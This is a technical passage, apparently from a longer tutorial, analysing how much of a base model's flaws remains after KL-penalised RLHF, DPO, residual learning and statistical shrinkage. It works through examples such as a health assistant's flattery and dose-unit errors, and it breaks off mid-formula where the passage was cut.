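DPO fits the ratio of the new policy to the reference model to people's choices, so the new policy keeps the reference's own preference in addition to what it learns from those choices. In the example above, DPO also ends at 27%. DPO is therefore not a fitted residual, even though the reference model appears in its loss. With $\beta=1$, a fitted residual would instead use the loss $-\log\sigma(\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l))$, where $\pi$ combines the base and its correction. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as entering DPO implicitly through the reference model.

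The base term in all these formulas comes from the reference model, which Rafailov and colleagues normally take from supervised fine-tuning. If that fine-tuning changed a flaw, the changed version carries over.

### The bias that Xiao and colleagues describe

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse the 27% problem in general. They show that even with a perfect reward model, the optimum of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the standard method for aligning language models, differs from people's preference shares. The two match in general only if $\beta=1$ and the base model gives all responses equal probability, which is not true of any useful language model.

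In the extreme case, the base model gives one of two responses practically no probability compared with the other, and tuning keeps that probability near zero even if many people prefer the response. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference collapse*. To see how often it might arise, they drew two random responses to each prompt from language models with 7 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. Under the base model, one response's share of the pair's total probability was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread.

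They suspect that differences in length are the cause, which seems plausible, since every extra token lowers a response's probability. But a long response may be improbable only because the same opinion can be worded in so many ways. The odds between two particular texts can then be extreme even though the base model is balanced between the two opinions they express, so these measurements probably overstate how often an opinion disappears.

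Switching to a different penalty doesn't help. KL is one of a family of measures called *f-divergences*, each built from a convex function $f$. With such a penalty, the best policy has the form

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,g\big((r(y)-\mu)/\beta\big),$$

where $g$ is the inverse of the derivative of $f$ and the constant $\mu$ makes the probabilities sum to one. (This holds when the derivative has an inverse and every probability stays above zero.) Xiao and colleagues leave out $\mu$, which matters for the size of the correction when the divergence isn't KL. Their conclusion survives, because $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ multiplies the result either way. Responses with equal reward still keep the base's odds.

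To fix this, they drop the base model from the penalty. They found that the optimum matches the reward model's preference shares only if the penalty is the entropy term of a maximum-entropy policy, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The objective becomes the average of $r(y)-\log\pi(y)$, and the best policy is proportional to $\exp(r(y))$. In the 60:40 example, this policy gives A 60%.

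It also discards everything else the base contributed, including fluency. The smaller model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. One sample from the larger model broke down into repeating the word "thank" hundreds of times.

Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which applies the entropy term to responses that are likely enough under the base model and keeps a KL penalty for the rest. They score each method by how far the tuned model's preferences diverge from the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. The conditional version reduced this score from 2.23 to 1.57 on the larger model and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the smaller one.

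Those are improvements of 29% and 41%, but they come from favourable settings, and both models are still well short of a match. With $\beta=0.1$, the larger model improved at best from 1.53 to 1.33, or about 13%. In the run that reached 1.57, the average response also more than doubled in length.

Removing the base model's influence helps with inherited flaws only where the reward model can tell the better response from the worse one. If it can't distinguish two responses, and both are likely enough to get the entropy term, the optimum gives them equal probability. If the base model chose the right dose unit over a wrong one nine times out of ten, the fine-tuned model would then choose it only five times out of ten.

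### Should a model match people's shares?

Matching shares may not be the right target. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognize it, but nobody wants it repeated as fact in half of the model's answers about it. They argue similarly that a developer wants code like the rare good examples in the training data, rather than the typical ones.

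Xiao and colleagues mostly agree, and require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. They argue for it with the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that always names the majority's favourite would not show the split.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the whole distribution matters even when one answer is best, as in translation. A model's probabilities can show how uncertain it is, and comparing many sampled answers often works better than taking the most probable one.

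A 60:40 split is also ambiguous. It might come from a population with two settled opinions, or from labellers who were tired or couldn't see much difference. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which labellers agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. If some of that disagreement comes from carelessness, a model that matches the shares will reproduce it.

The choice has to depend on the flaw. For the health assistant, matching the labellers' shares makes some sense for the value tilt, because patients differ over work and family, but it makes no sense for dose units. Flattery is more like dose units than it may appear, because the fact that 27% of labellers chose a flattering answer is a poor reason to flatter 27% of the time.

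The base model's term can shift the output away from the proportions of answers a developer wants, or keep the model from always giving the best answer when that is the goal. A small $\beta$ largely solves the second problem wherever the reward is highest for the best answer.

### Problems with many steps

A robot or software agent acts many times, and each action changes what it can do next. Both the correction and the base model's own objective, which nobody has written down, therefore have to include effects on later steps.

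Li, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Q-Learning*, showed how to combine the base's reward with a new one without recovering the base's reward. The goal is the best maximum-entropy policy for the reward $\omega r+r_{\mathrm{add}}$, where $r$ is the base's unknown reward, $\omega$ is its weight and $r_{\mathrm{add}}$ is the new reward. The base's entropy weight is $\lambda$, and the new policy's is $\hat\lambda$.

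Write $Q$ for the base's long-run value of an action and $\hat Q$ for its value under the combined reward. The method learns only the difference, $Q_R=\hat Q-\omega Q$. The derivation starts from the equation for $\hat Q$, which contains the unknown $r$:

1. Replace $r(s,a)$ with $Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, the base's value for the action minus the discounted value of the next state.
2. Replace each remaining $Q(s',a')$ with $\lambda\log\pi(a'\mid s')+V(s')$, which holds for any maximum-entropy policy.
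3. The two $V(s')$ terms now have opposite signs and cancel.

The result is an update that uses only the new reward and the base's probabilities:

$$Q_R(s,a)\leftarrow r_{\mathrm{add}}(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\hat\lambda\log\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\frac{Q_R(s',a')+\omega\lambda\log\pi(a'\mid s')}{\hat\lambda}\right)\right].$$

Repeating this update until $Q_R$ converges gives a policy proportional to $\exp\big((Q_R+\omega\lambda\log\pi)/\hat\lambda\big)$. Developers rarely know $\lambda$, so they tune the product $\omega'=\omega\lambda$ as a single number. The log-odds formula still holds, with the gap in $Q_R$ replacing the reward gap. The odds between two actions with the same immediate reward can therefore change if the actions lead to different futures.

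The derivation assumes that the base is an optimal maximum-entropy policy for $r$. Almost any base is optimal for some reward, so the important assumption is that $r$ describes the task. A base that parks badly is optimal for a reward that favours bad parking, and Residual Q-Learning adds the new reward to that one.

In a parking simulation, Li and colleagues added a penalty for touching the boundaries of the parking space. They started from either a base trained on the parking reward or a weaker base that imitated the first.

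| Policy | Parked successfully | Never touched a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Trained base | 99% | 58% |
| Trained base, corrected | 99% | 96% |
| Imitating base | 71% | 11% |
| Imitating base, corrected | 84% | 66% |

The correction achieved its purpose in both cases, but it only partly fixed the imitator's poor parking. Li and colleagues think the parking improved because the boundary penalty happened to guide the car into the space, which the imitator had trouble finding. They suggest adding some obvious requirements of the original task, such as avoiding collisions, to the new reward. The correction would then be rewarded for repairing such flaws.

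The base model's probabilities also have to be informative in situations the *corrected* policy reaches. A base model that always drives in the left lane may have learned little about the right one, so a correction that moves the car there relies on the base's behavior in unfamiliar situations.

Li and colleagues also added a KL penalty to the reward and trained with a standard algorithm, but it failed to learn to park. The same algorithm failed again when they gave it a reward mathematically equivalent to Residual Q-Learning's, so the difficulty seems to lie at least partly in the optimisation rather than in the KL objective.

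### Separate weights for the base and for randomness

A KL penalty uses one number for two jobs. Written out, $-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi)$ is $\beta\log\pi-\beta\log\pi_\theta$. The first part rewards actions the base favours, and the second rewards randomness. Wang and colleagues separate them in Residual Policy Gradient, which gives each action the reward

$$r_{\mathrm{add}}+\omega'\log\pi-\hat\lambda\log\pi_\theta.$$

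The KL penalty is the special case $\omega'=\hat\lambda=\beta$. For a single choice, the log-odds under the best policy are

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\omega'}{\hat\lambda}\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}+\frac{r_{\mathrm{add}}(y_1)-r_{\mathrm{add}}(y_2)}{\hat\lambda}.$$

The developer can now weaken the base model's term directly. If the ratio $\omega'/\hat\lambda$ is one half, the new odds start from the square root of the base model's odds, so a preference of 99 to 1 falls to about 10 to 1 before any correction. A ratio of 2 would strengthen the same preference to 9,801 to 1. In the entropy-only method of Xiao and colleagues, the ratio is zero.

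The methods give quite different results on the two constructed examples. Here $\beta$ and $\hat\lambda$ are both 1.

| Method | Share for A (base 20%, people 60%) | Base odds of 99:1 after a zero correction |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or DPO | 27% | 99:1 |
| Half weight on the base | 43% | 10:1 |
| Entropy only | 60% | 1:1 |
| Fitted residual, full coverage | 60% | 99:1 |

A lower weight reduces the base model's good tendencies along with its bad ones. At a ratio of one half, a model that answers Canberra 95% of the time would do so only 81% of the time before any correction. Rare, meaningless tokens are a bigger worry. If a base model gave one sensible token nearly all the probability and spread 0.05% evenly over 50,000 meaningless ones, taking square roots and rescaling would give the meaningless tokens 83% of the total, unless the new reward held them down. Weakening the base model this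 way is much safer for a robot with a few sensible actions than for a language model with a huge vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues tested the separate weights on simulated robots. Under a KL penalty, their four-legged robot lost most of its skill at the original task, running forward, and scored 369 on it. With separate weights, it scored 1,341. Its total score on both tasks was 5,568, compared with 4,019 under the KL penalty and 6,185 for a policy trained on both tasks from the start.

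On a two-legged runner, the two methods scored almost the same. On a one-legged hopper, separate weights raised the total from 3,864 to 4,401, but the base scored 5,134 without any tuning. Wang and colleagues again attribute the shortfall to a base that breaks the theory's assumptions. An extra setting gives the developer more room to compensate for that, but finding a good value still takes experiments.

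### When training stops before the optimum

All of these formulas describe the end point of training. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach the right one, and an unfinished run can have both problems.

A simple case shows which flaws lag behind. Take a policy with two responses and let training adjust its log-odds $\ell$ directly. If $p$ is the probability of the first response and $\Delta r$ is its reward advantage, the slope of the KL-penalised objective is

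$$\frac{dJ}{d\ell}=p(1-p)\big[\Delta r-\beta(\ell-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

The bracket reaches zero at the optimum, but until then $p(1-p)$ scales how fast the model changes. This factor is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 for odds of 99 to 1, so with the same reward gap, the 99-to-1 preference initially changes about 25 times more slowly. A model that hardly ever produces the better response has few chances to learn from it. If training stops early, the base model's strongest habits will be furthest from the values the formula predicts.

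DPO doesn't have this particular lag, because it learns from responses already in the data and its initial push on the log-odds is the same however strongly the base model favors one response. In a real network, the two responses share weights with everything else, so neither rule holds exactly.

Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping can reduce the bias they describe, but it can't eliminate it, because the target itself is biased. Whether it reduces the bias at all depends on where the optimum lies. In the 60:40 example with $\beta=0.1$, training moves the share for A from 20% towards 94%, so a developer who stops at the right moment could get 60%. With $\beta=1$, training moves the share from 20% towards 27%, so stopping early leaves it further from 60%.

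*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with simply stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from the base. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm many RLHF systems use, also limits how far the policy can move at each step. So a developer can't safely rely on the formula with the nominal $\beta$. It is better to measure how far the log-odds have moved on a few covered comparisons and compare that with $\Delta r/\beta$.

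Rafailov and colleagues provide some evidence that real runs fall short of the KL optimum. They trained a model to write positive film reviews, using a classifier as the true reward, and plotted reward against distance from the reference model over 22 runs. DPO got more reward than PPO at every distance, even when PPO had access to the true reward. No policy can get more reward than the KL optimum at the same distance from the reference, so the PPO runs can't have reached it.

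If every label on a pair favours the same response, the DPO loss keeps falling as the log-odds in favour of that response grow, and no finite value minimises it. This is common because many datasets have only one label per pair. The penalty strength then affects how fast the policy moves away from the base, and how much of the flaw remains on that pair depends on when the developer stops training.

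## Estimating how much of a flaw remains with shrinkage

A fitted residual gives the right answer when data are plentiful and cover every comparison that matters. When data are limited and noisy, developers usually penalise large corrections, which keeps the result closer to the base. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. In simple cases, a formula gives the share of a flaw that remains. That share gets smaller as relevant data accumulate, unlike the part left by counting the base twice.

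### A single flaw

Suppose the base assigns the value $b$ to some quantity, such as the reward gap between two kinds of answer, while the intended value is $\theta$. The flaw is $d=b-\theta$. A learner has $n$ noisy measurements $y_1,\dots,y_n$ of $\theta$, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and chooses the correction $c$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-b-c)^2+k\,c^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

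$$c=\frac{n}{n+k}\,(\bar y-b),$$

where $\bar y$ is the average measurement. Since $\bar y$ equals $\theta$ on average, the correction removes $n/(n+k)$ of the flaw on average and leaves

$$\text{remaining share}=\frac{k}{n+k}.$$

The penalty has the same effect as $k$ extra measurements that all agree with the base. *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses* (Kuzborskij and Orabona, 2018) shows that the equivalence behind this also holds for linear models with many features: penalising a model's distance from an earlier model is the same as learning a separate correction and penalising its size. In Bayesian terms, the earlier model is the learner's best guess before seeing the new data.

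In a constructed example, the flaw is 1, the noise variance is 4, the pull is worth 4 measurements and the learner has 12 real ones. On average, 4/16 or 25% of the flaw remains. The mean squared error has one part from the remaining flaw and one from noise:

$$\left(\frac{k}{n+k}\right)^2 d^2+\frac{n\sigma^2}{(n+k)^2}=0.0625+0.1875=0.25.$$

Using the data alone would give an error of 4/12, or 0.33, and using the base alone would give 1. The error is lowest when $k=\sigma^2/d^2$, which is 4 here. The most accurate setting therefore leaves a quarter of the flaw, because removing more would add more error from noise than it eliminated.

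The pull helps only if the flaw is fairly small. If the flaw were 3 and everything else stayed the same, the error would be 0.75, more than twice the error from using the data alone. Developers seldom know the size of a flaw in advance, so they usually can't calculate the best $k$.

The 25% is also an average over many possible data sets. The noise in this example gives the estimate a standard deviation of 0.43. If the noise follows a bell curve, a single training run has about a 28% chance of leaving more than half of the flaw in place, and about a 28% chance of overshooting and creating a smaller flaw in the opposite direction.

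*VERITAS* (2025), a method for improving data that combine images and text, uses the same formula. It computes separate weights for each subject area and pulls them towards the overall average. An area with $N$ examples keeps $N/(N+100)$ of its own weights, so an area with 100 examples ends up halfway between its own weights and the average. *VERITAS* calls this James-Stein shrinkage, but it fixes the constant at 100, while the James-Stein method described below uses the data to set the strength of the pull.

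### Several flaws at once

A real correction changes many things at once. Call each pattern of change a *direction*, for example less flattery or more weight on family. The standard penalty, *ridge*, adds up the squared sizes of the corrections and multiplies the total by a strength $\lambda$ (not the entropy weight that had this symbol earlier). If the directions are uncorrelated in the data, the learner treats each one separately, and

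$$\text{remaining share in direction } i=\frac{\lambda}{s_i+\lambda}.$$

Here $s_i$ is how much information the data contain about direction $i$. It grows with the number of examples and with how much they vary along that direction. For $n$ plain measurements of one quantity, $s=n$ and $\lambda=k$, which gives the earlier formula.

For the health assistant, suppose that $\lambda=5$ and that the data contain 95 units of information on flattery, 5 on the value tilt and none on the dose-unit error. The correction then leaves 5% of the flattery, 50% of the value tilt and all of the dose-unit error. Cutting $\lambda$ to 0.5 would leave only 9% of the value tilt, but still all of the dose-unit error.

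These shares apply to rewards or log-odds, so they don't translate directly into how often users see a flaw. In the earlier flattery example, the base model flattered 88% of the time and people's choices implied a target of 27%. If 5% of that gap in log-odds remains after fine-tuning, the model flatters 30% of the time, and if half remains, it flatters 62% of the time.

Directions in real data rarely match the categories that a developer has in mind. Suppose flattering answers in the data are always long and plain ones always short. A developer can then tell from the data that something is wrong with long, flattering answers, but not whether the problem is the length or the flattery. Ridge splits the correction equally between the two. If the base's only flaw is that it gives 1 point too many for flattery, ridge with plentiful data of this kind will leave half a point for flattery and add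 a penalty of half a point for length. The scores of long, flattering answers will look fully corrected in testing, but short, flattering answers will still score half a point too high.

Overlap between errors can also help. Suppose the base model makes a milder version of the dose-unit error in English, where the data hold 95 units of information about it. If this shared part accounts for 60% of the error in the other language, the correction removes all but 5% of that part and leaves 43% of the total error (5% of 60%, plus the other 40%).

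### Stopping early

Developers often train without an explicit penalty and stop after a while. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares this with ridge for linear models. Its analysis starts from zero, but the same analysis applies when starting from a base if the model learns the difference from that base. With very small training steps, the share of the flaw remaining at time $t$ is $\exp(-ts)$. The paper matches the two methods by setting $t=1/\lambda$, which is 0.2 in the running example.

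| Flaw | Information | Ridge, $\lambda=5$ | Stopped at $t=0.2$ | Stopped at $t=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 95 | 5% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Value tilt | 5 | 50% | 37% | 5% |
| Dose-unit error | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Early stopping separates the flaws more sharply than ridge does, removing well-covered flaws almost at once and poorly covered ones much later. Even so, the two methods have similar overall accuracy. Ali and colleagues prove that with $t=1/\lambda$, the expected squared error of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. If a developer tunes both as well as possible, the ratio is at most 1.22, averaged over true values that are equally likely to lie in any direction.

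A developer who watches only the average training loss might stop at $t=0.2$, because most of the data concerns flattery and the loss on that data has stopped improving. More than a third of the value tilt would remain.

### Letting the data set the pull

A fixed pull toward the base works badly when the base is far from the truth, as Efron and Morris pointed out in a 1971 article about Bayesian estimates that start from a fixed guess. A learner with at least three quantities to estimate can avoid this problem, but the method has its own drawback.

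Take $m$ separate quantities and one measurement of each, with a noise variance of 1. Using the measurements as they stand gives a total expected squared error of $m$. For one or two quantities, no method does at least as well for every set of true values and better for some. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved that such a method exists for three or more. In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula for one. Centred on the base's values $b_i$, with measurements $x_i$, it is

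$$\hat\theta_i=b_i+\left(1-\frac{m-2}{S}\right)(x_i-b_i),\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-b_i)^2.$$

The shrinkage estimator's expected total error is below $m$ wherever the base lies. Stein's informal explanation is that noise makes the measurements look further from the base than the truth is, adding about $m$ to the squared distance $S$. The learner can therefore tell roughly how much of the apparent disagreement is noise. The pull toward the base weakens as $S$ grows, so it is strong when the base is good and nearly disappears when the base is terrible. With a perfect base, the expected total error is 2, however many quantities there are.

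The guarantee covers only the total. In a constructed example, the base is right about nine of ten quantities but off by 4 on the tenth. $S$ then averages 26, with 10 from noise and 16 from the flaw. If $S$ always equaled its average, the formula would give a pull of 8/26, and 31% of the flaw would remain.

| Expected squared error | Data alone | Plug-in approximation | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine correct quantities | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
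| The flawed quantity | 1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Total | 10 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

The approximation is too optimistic because $S$ varies, and the pull is strongest when $S$ is small. James and Stein give an exact formula for the total error, and a similar calculation gives the error for the flawed quantity. The pull reduces the total error but nearly triples the error in the one quantity that needed correcting.

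The error in a single quantity can grow much larger when there are more quantities. Stein estimated that it can reach about $m/4$ for $m$ quantities, so with 1,000 quantities it would be about 250 times the error of the data alone. He advised splitting very large problems into natural groups and shrinking each group separately. If the developer in the example grouped the flawed quantity with two others and shrank the remaining seven as another group, the total error would fall to about 4.9 and the flawed quantity's error to about 1.2. For the health assistant, this could mean estimating corrections to doses separately from corrections to style.

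Stein also noted that little or no improvement may be possible if what matters is the largest single error. Someone whose main fear is a thousandfold dose error shouldn't take much comfort from a low total error.

### Limiting the pull on any one quantity

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used baseball to illustrate both the benefit and the danger of shrinkage. They predicted 18 players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from their averages after 45 at-bats, shrinking each one toward the group average. After a transformation that gave every player roughly equal noise, shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01.

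Roberto Clemente was a much better hitter than the rest of the group. He had hit .400 when the estimate was made and went on to hit .346, but the shrunken estimate was only .290. The group average was like a base model with a large flaw in its estimate for one player.

Their remedy, *limited translation*, keeps the shrunken estimate within a set distance of the raw measurement. With a limit of 0.68 standard deviations, Clemente's estimate became .351. In theory, this limit reduces the worst expected error for any single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw measurement, while keeping 80% of shrinkage's overall reduction in error.

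The limit can make an estimate worse, as it did for Thurman Munson, who had hit only .178 when the estimates were made and then hit .316. His early average was mostly bad luck, so the pull towards the group was right, and limiting it raised his error from 1.08 to 1.49. His error was the largest in the sample with either method. Limited translation keeps estimates closer to the measurements, which helps in unusual cases that a base gets wrong but hurts when a measurement is unusual only by chance. For a dose-unit error this is probably a good trade, provided that the data contain at least some measurements of it for the estimate to stay close to.

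### What different penalties leave behind

If the data cover a large flaw and a small one equally well, ridge leaves the same share of each. Other ways of restricting a correction have different effects.

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute sizes of the corrections. When the directions are uncorrelated, it shrinks each correction by a fixed amount, or to zero if it is smaller than that. A cap limits the size of each correction. Robot engineers sometimes cap a learned residual action in this way. A low-rank update can only change the model along a few directions. Developers can also train without a penalty and then average the resulting weights with those of the base model.

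The table shows how much of three made-up flaws of different sizes would remain, ignoring noise. The ridge penalty leaves 25% of each flaw, the lasso threshold is 1, and the cap is 2. The low-rank update covers only the direction of the largest flaw, and averaging gives the base model half the weight.

| Method | Flaw of 4 | Flaw of 1 | Flaw of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
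| Lasso | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cap | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-rank update | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Averaging with the base | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The lasso suits a base with a few large flaws. It is a poor choice for a flaw like the value tilt if that consists of slight preferences spread over hundreds of words. Each preference might fall below the threshold and survive uncorrected, even though together they change the model's advice. A low-rank update could correct all of those preferences at once if they share a direction. However, training tends to use its limited number of directions for whatever reduces the loss most, and a rare flaw contributes little to the loss.

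Bastani (2018), in *Predicting with Proxies*, analysed the lasso for cases where plentiful data on a related task stand in for scarce data on the real one. Her method has two steps:

1. Fit a model to the plentiful *proxy* data, with no penalty.
2. Fit a model to the scarce *gold* data, with a lasso penalty on its difference from the first.

Suppose there are $D$ features and the proxy model is wrong on only $q$ of them. With enough proxy data, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the error of Bastani's method is proportional to $q/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of gold examples. Using the gold data alone gives an error at least proportional to $D/\sqrt{n}$. Bastani also proved that two common shortcuts, averaging the two models and fitting one model to both datasets with extra weight on the gold examples, can improve on the error of the better separate model by at most a constant factor.

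In one test, Bastani used clicks on Expedia hotel listings as the proxy and bookings as the real target. With over two million listings shown to customers, she could see that the models of clicks and bookings were nearly the same except for price, because people click on expensive hotels that they don't book. She then gave the method random samples of 10,000. It closed half the gap in predictive performance between the best shortcut and a model trained on the full data. But it identified price as a source of error in only about 70% of the trials, even though price was the one dominant flaw and the method was designed for that situation.

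Her medical example is closer to the health assistant. A diabetes risk model from other healthcare providers relied on a diagnosis of impaired fasting glucose, which 4.6% of their patients had, compared with only 0.6% at the target provider. A physician suggested that doctors there were less willing to make patients fast for the test. The learned correction often picked out this feature, which gave the researchers a specific difference to investigate.

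When Bastani simulated a proxy that was slightly wrong on every feature, her method did only a little better than simpler methods. A developer therefore needs some reason to think the base model has few flaws before choosing a lasso.

### Preference data

The formulas so far assume numerical measurements, but preference data record only which of two responses someone chose. Near the best fit, the same formula works approximately. If a person picks the first response with probability $p$ and the two responses differ by $x$ along a direction, then the comparison adds

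$$p(1-p)\,x^2$$

to the information $s$ on that direction. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no choice, which Bastani also uses in extending her results to logistic models. It is 0.25 for a 50:50 comparison, 0.09 for 90:10 and about 0.01 for 99:1.

This explains how thousands of pairs can amount to only 95 units of information. If people were nearly evenly split on the 4,000 flattery pairs, and the responses in each pair differed by 0.31 on a flattery scale, the total would be 4,000 × 0.25 × 0.31², or about 95. The 150 pairs on values would supply 5 units if their responses differed by 0.37. To reduce the value tilt from 50% to 5%, the developer would need 19 times as much information, or about 2,850 such pairs. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 pairs to bring their two bases close together, but those pairs came from general preference data, and perhaps few of them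 had much to do with values.

The approximation is reasonable even for a fairly large flaw. In the flattery example, people's choices and the base differ by 3 points. With 25 comparisons ($x=1$) and $\lambda=5$, the formula predicts that 50% of the flaw remains, while solving the penalised problem exactly gives 46%.

Shrinkage is less reliable when labellers all agree. Suppose a base model chooses the wrong dose unit 88% of the time and every labeller prefers the right one. With $\lambda=5$, the model still chooses the wrong unit 66% of the time after ten such comparisons, and 18% of the time after a hundred. Unanimous choices show which answer is better but give little information about how much better, so the penalty strongly influences the result. For an error like this, a developer should weaken the penalty or enforce the rule directly.

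### When the pull is worth having

Shrinking towards the base preserves its strengths as well as its flaws. In the example with ten quantities, shrinkage more than halved the error on each of the nine that the base already had right. Stein considered a particularly favourable case, in which the starting guess comes from an earlier experiment on the same quantities. With many quantities, shrinking towards that guess does almost as well as pooling the two experiments with the best possible weights. A base is in a similar position if its errors are mostly random noise from an earlier sample rather than systematic.

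In *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested shrinkage on three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to follow instructions and had GPT-4 score its answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Pull towards the base | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
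| Pull towards the base, then averaging with it | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |
| Pull towards zero | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Pull towards zero, then averaging with the base | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |

Staying closer to the base improved performance on the task the models were trained for. Hao and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting, and also found that averaging helped Llama-3-8B keep more of its general knowledge. But pulling the weights towards zero worked better than pulling them towards the base on two of the three models, so part of the gain seems to come from restraining the weights, whatever they are pulled towards. The scores also don't measure whether any particular flaw survived. According to the linear formulas, averaging would keep some of every flaw along with the knowledge.

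The benefit can also be negligible. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied James-Stein shrinkage to forecasts on groups of related questions, pulling each forecast towards its group's average. Accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, either with the classic formula or with variants that allowed for unequal noise or worked in log-odds. In 1972 the statistician John Tukey predicted that shrinkage would reduce error by at most 10% in practical problems. Efron and Morris answered with three examples in which error fell by more than half. The benefit depends on how accurate the starting guess is relative to the noise in the data, and this varies between problems.

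Some methods strengthen the pull toward the base model where it disagrees with the new data. *PriFT* (2026) gives less weight to training tokens that have low probability under the pretrained model, to preserve that model's existing knowledge. This makes sense if those tokens are mostly noise. But if the base model assigns high probability to "milligrams" where the training text correctly has "micrograms", the method would give less weight to the correct token and so reduce the information on the flaw that most needs correcting.

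### Where the linear model fails

All of these formulas are for linear models, and neural networks aren't linear. Near the base, though, a network's output $f$ changes almost linearly with small changes to its weights. In this approximation, how far a correction spreads from one prompt to another depends on the overlap between their gradients, which record how the output for each prompt responds to each weight:

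$$K(x',x)=\nabla f_0(x')\cdot\nabla f_0(x).$$

If the network trains on a single prompt $x$ with target $y$ and a ridge penalty on changes to the weights, its output on another prompt $x'$ changes by

$$\frac{K(x',x)}{K(x,x)+\lambda}\,\big(y-f_0(x)\big).$$

Suppose $K(x,x)=95$ and $\lambda=5$, and an English dose prompt has half as much overlap with a dose prompt in another language as it has with itself. Correcting an error of 1 point in English would then move the answer in the other language by 0.475 points. With no overlap, that answer would not move. A developer with access to the weights could calculate these overlaps before training to see whether a correction is likely to affect a flaw the data don't cover.

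*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) examines when this approximation holds. It proves that, for squared loss and a smooth network, a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights limits how far the fine-tuned network can stray from its linear version. The limit loosens as training continues, and a very strong penalty can hurt performance on the new task. The paper also cites earlier results in which fine-tuning without such a penalty did not always behave linearly.

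Long training causes a deeper problem because it changes the network's internal features, and the directions change with them. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a fast stage that suppresses behaviours and a slower one in which internal representations drift. In a simplified model with fixed features, the first update to the output layer is proportional to the difference between the old and new target probabilities. This matches the linear picture, in which training changes only what the new data contradict. Once the features drift, a flaw that the data never touched can shrink or grow, and the formula can't predict which.

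A developer can test the linear model by measuring how much of a flaw remains after training on different amounts of data with the same penalty. If the formula holds, one divided by the remaining share rises linearly with the number of relevant pairs. For example, if 50% of a flaw remains after 150 relevant pairs, 10% should remain after 1,350. If 40% remains instead, either the additional pairs carry much less information than the first ones or the linear model doesn't fit.

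## What transfer learning bounds do and do not guarantee

To use the shrinkage formulas, a developer has to know how much information the data hold about each flaw. Developers can know less and still use the *bounds* from learning theory, which are upper limits on a model's error. These hold for every problem that meets certain assumptions, including problems with flaws nobody has noticed. But they limit only the average error, and usually only on inputs like those in the correction data.

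### A fixed base and a learned addition

In *hypothesis transfer learning*, a learner receives a finished predictor and a small set of new examples, without the data that produced the predictor. Kuzborskij and Orabona study a learner that leaves the predictor fixed and adds a linear correction. Let $h_b(x)$ be the base's output for an input $x$, and let $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m)$ be the correction data. The learner picks

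$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \ell\big(\langle w,x_i\rangle+h_b(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

and then predicts $h(x)=\langle\hat w,x\rangle+h_b(x)$. Here $w$ holds one weight for each feature of the input, $\langle w,x\rangle$ is the weighted sum of the features, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\Omega$ measures the size of the correction, which costs more when $\lambda$ is larger. Because the base's output is inside the loss, this is a fitted residual. With squared loss and $\Omega(w)=\|w\|^2$ it is ridge, although $\lambda$ now multiplies a penalty set against an average loss instead of a sum. The base can be any network, since the learner uses only its outputs.

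The *risk* $R(h)$ of a predictor $h$ is its average loss on new inputs from the task, and $\hat R(h)$ is its average loss on the correction data. The *source risk* $R_{\mathrm{src}}=R(h_b)$ is the risk of the uncorrected base model $h_b$ on the new task.

Kuzborskij and Orabona's first bound, from 2013, covers squared loss. It uses the *leave-one-out error* $\hat R_{\mathrm{loo}}$, which comes from training $m$ times, each time omitting one example and testing on it. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

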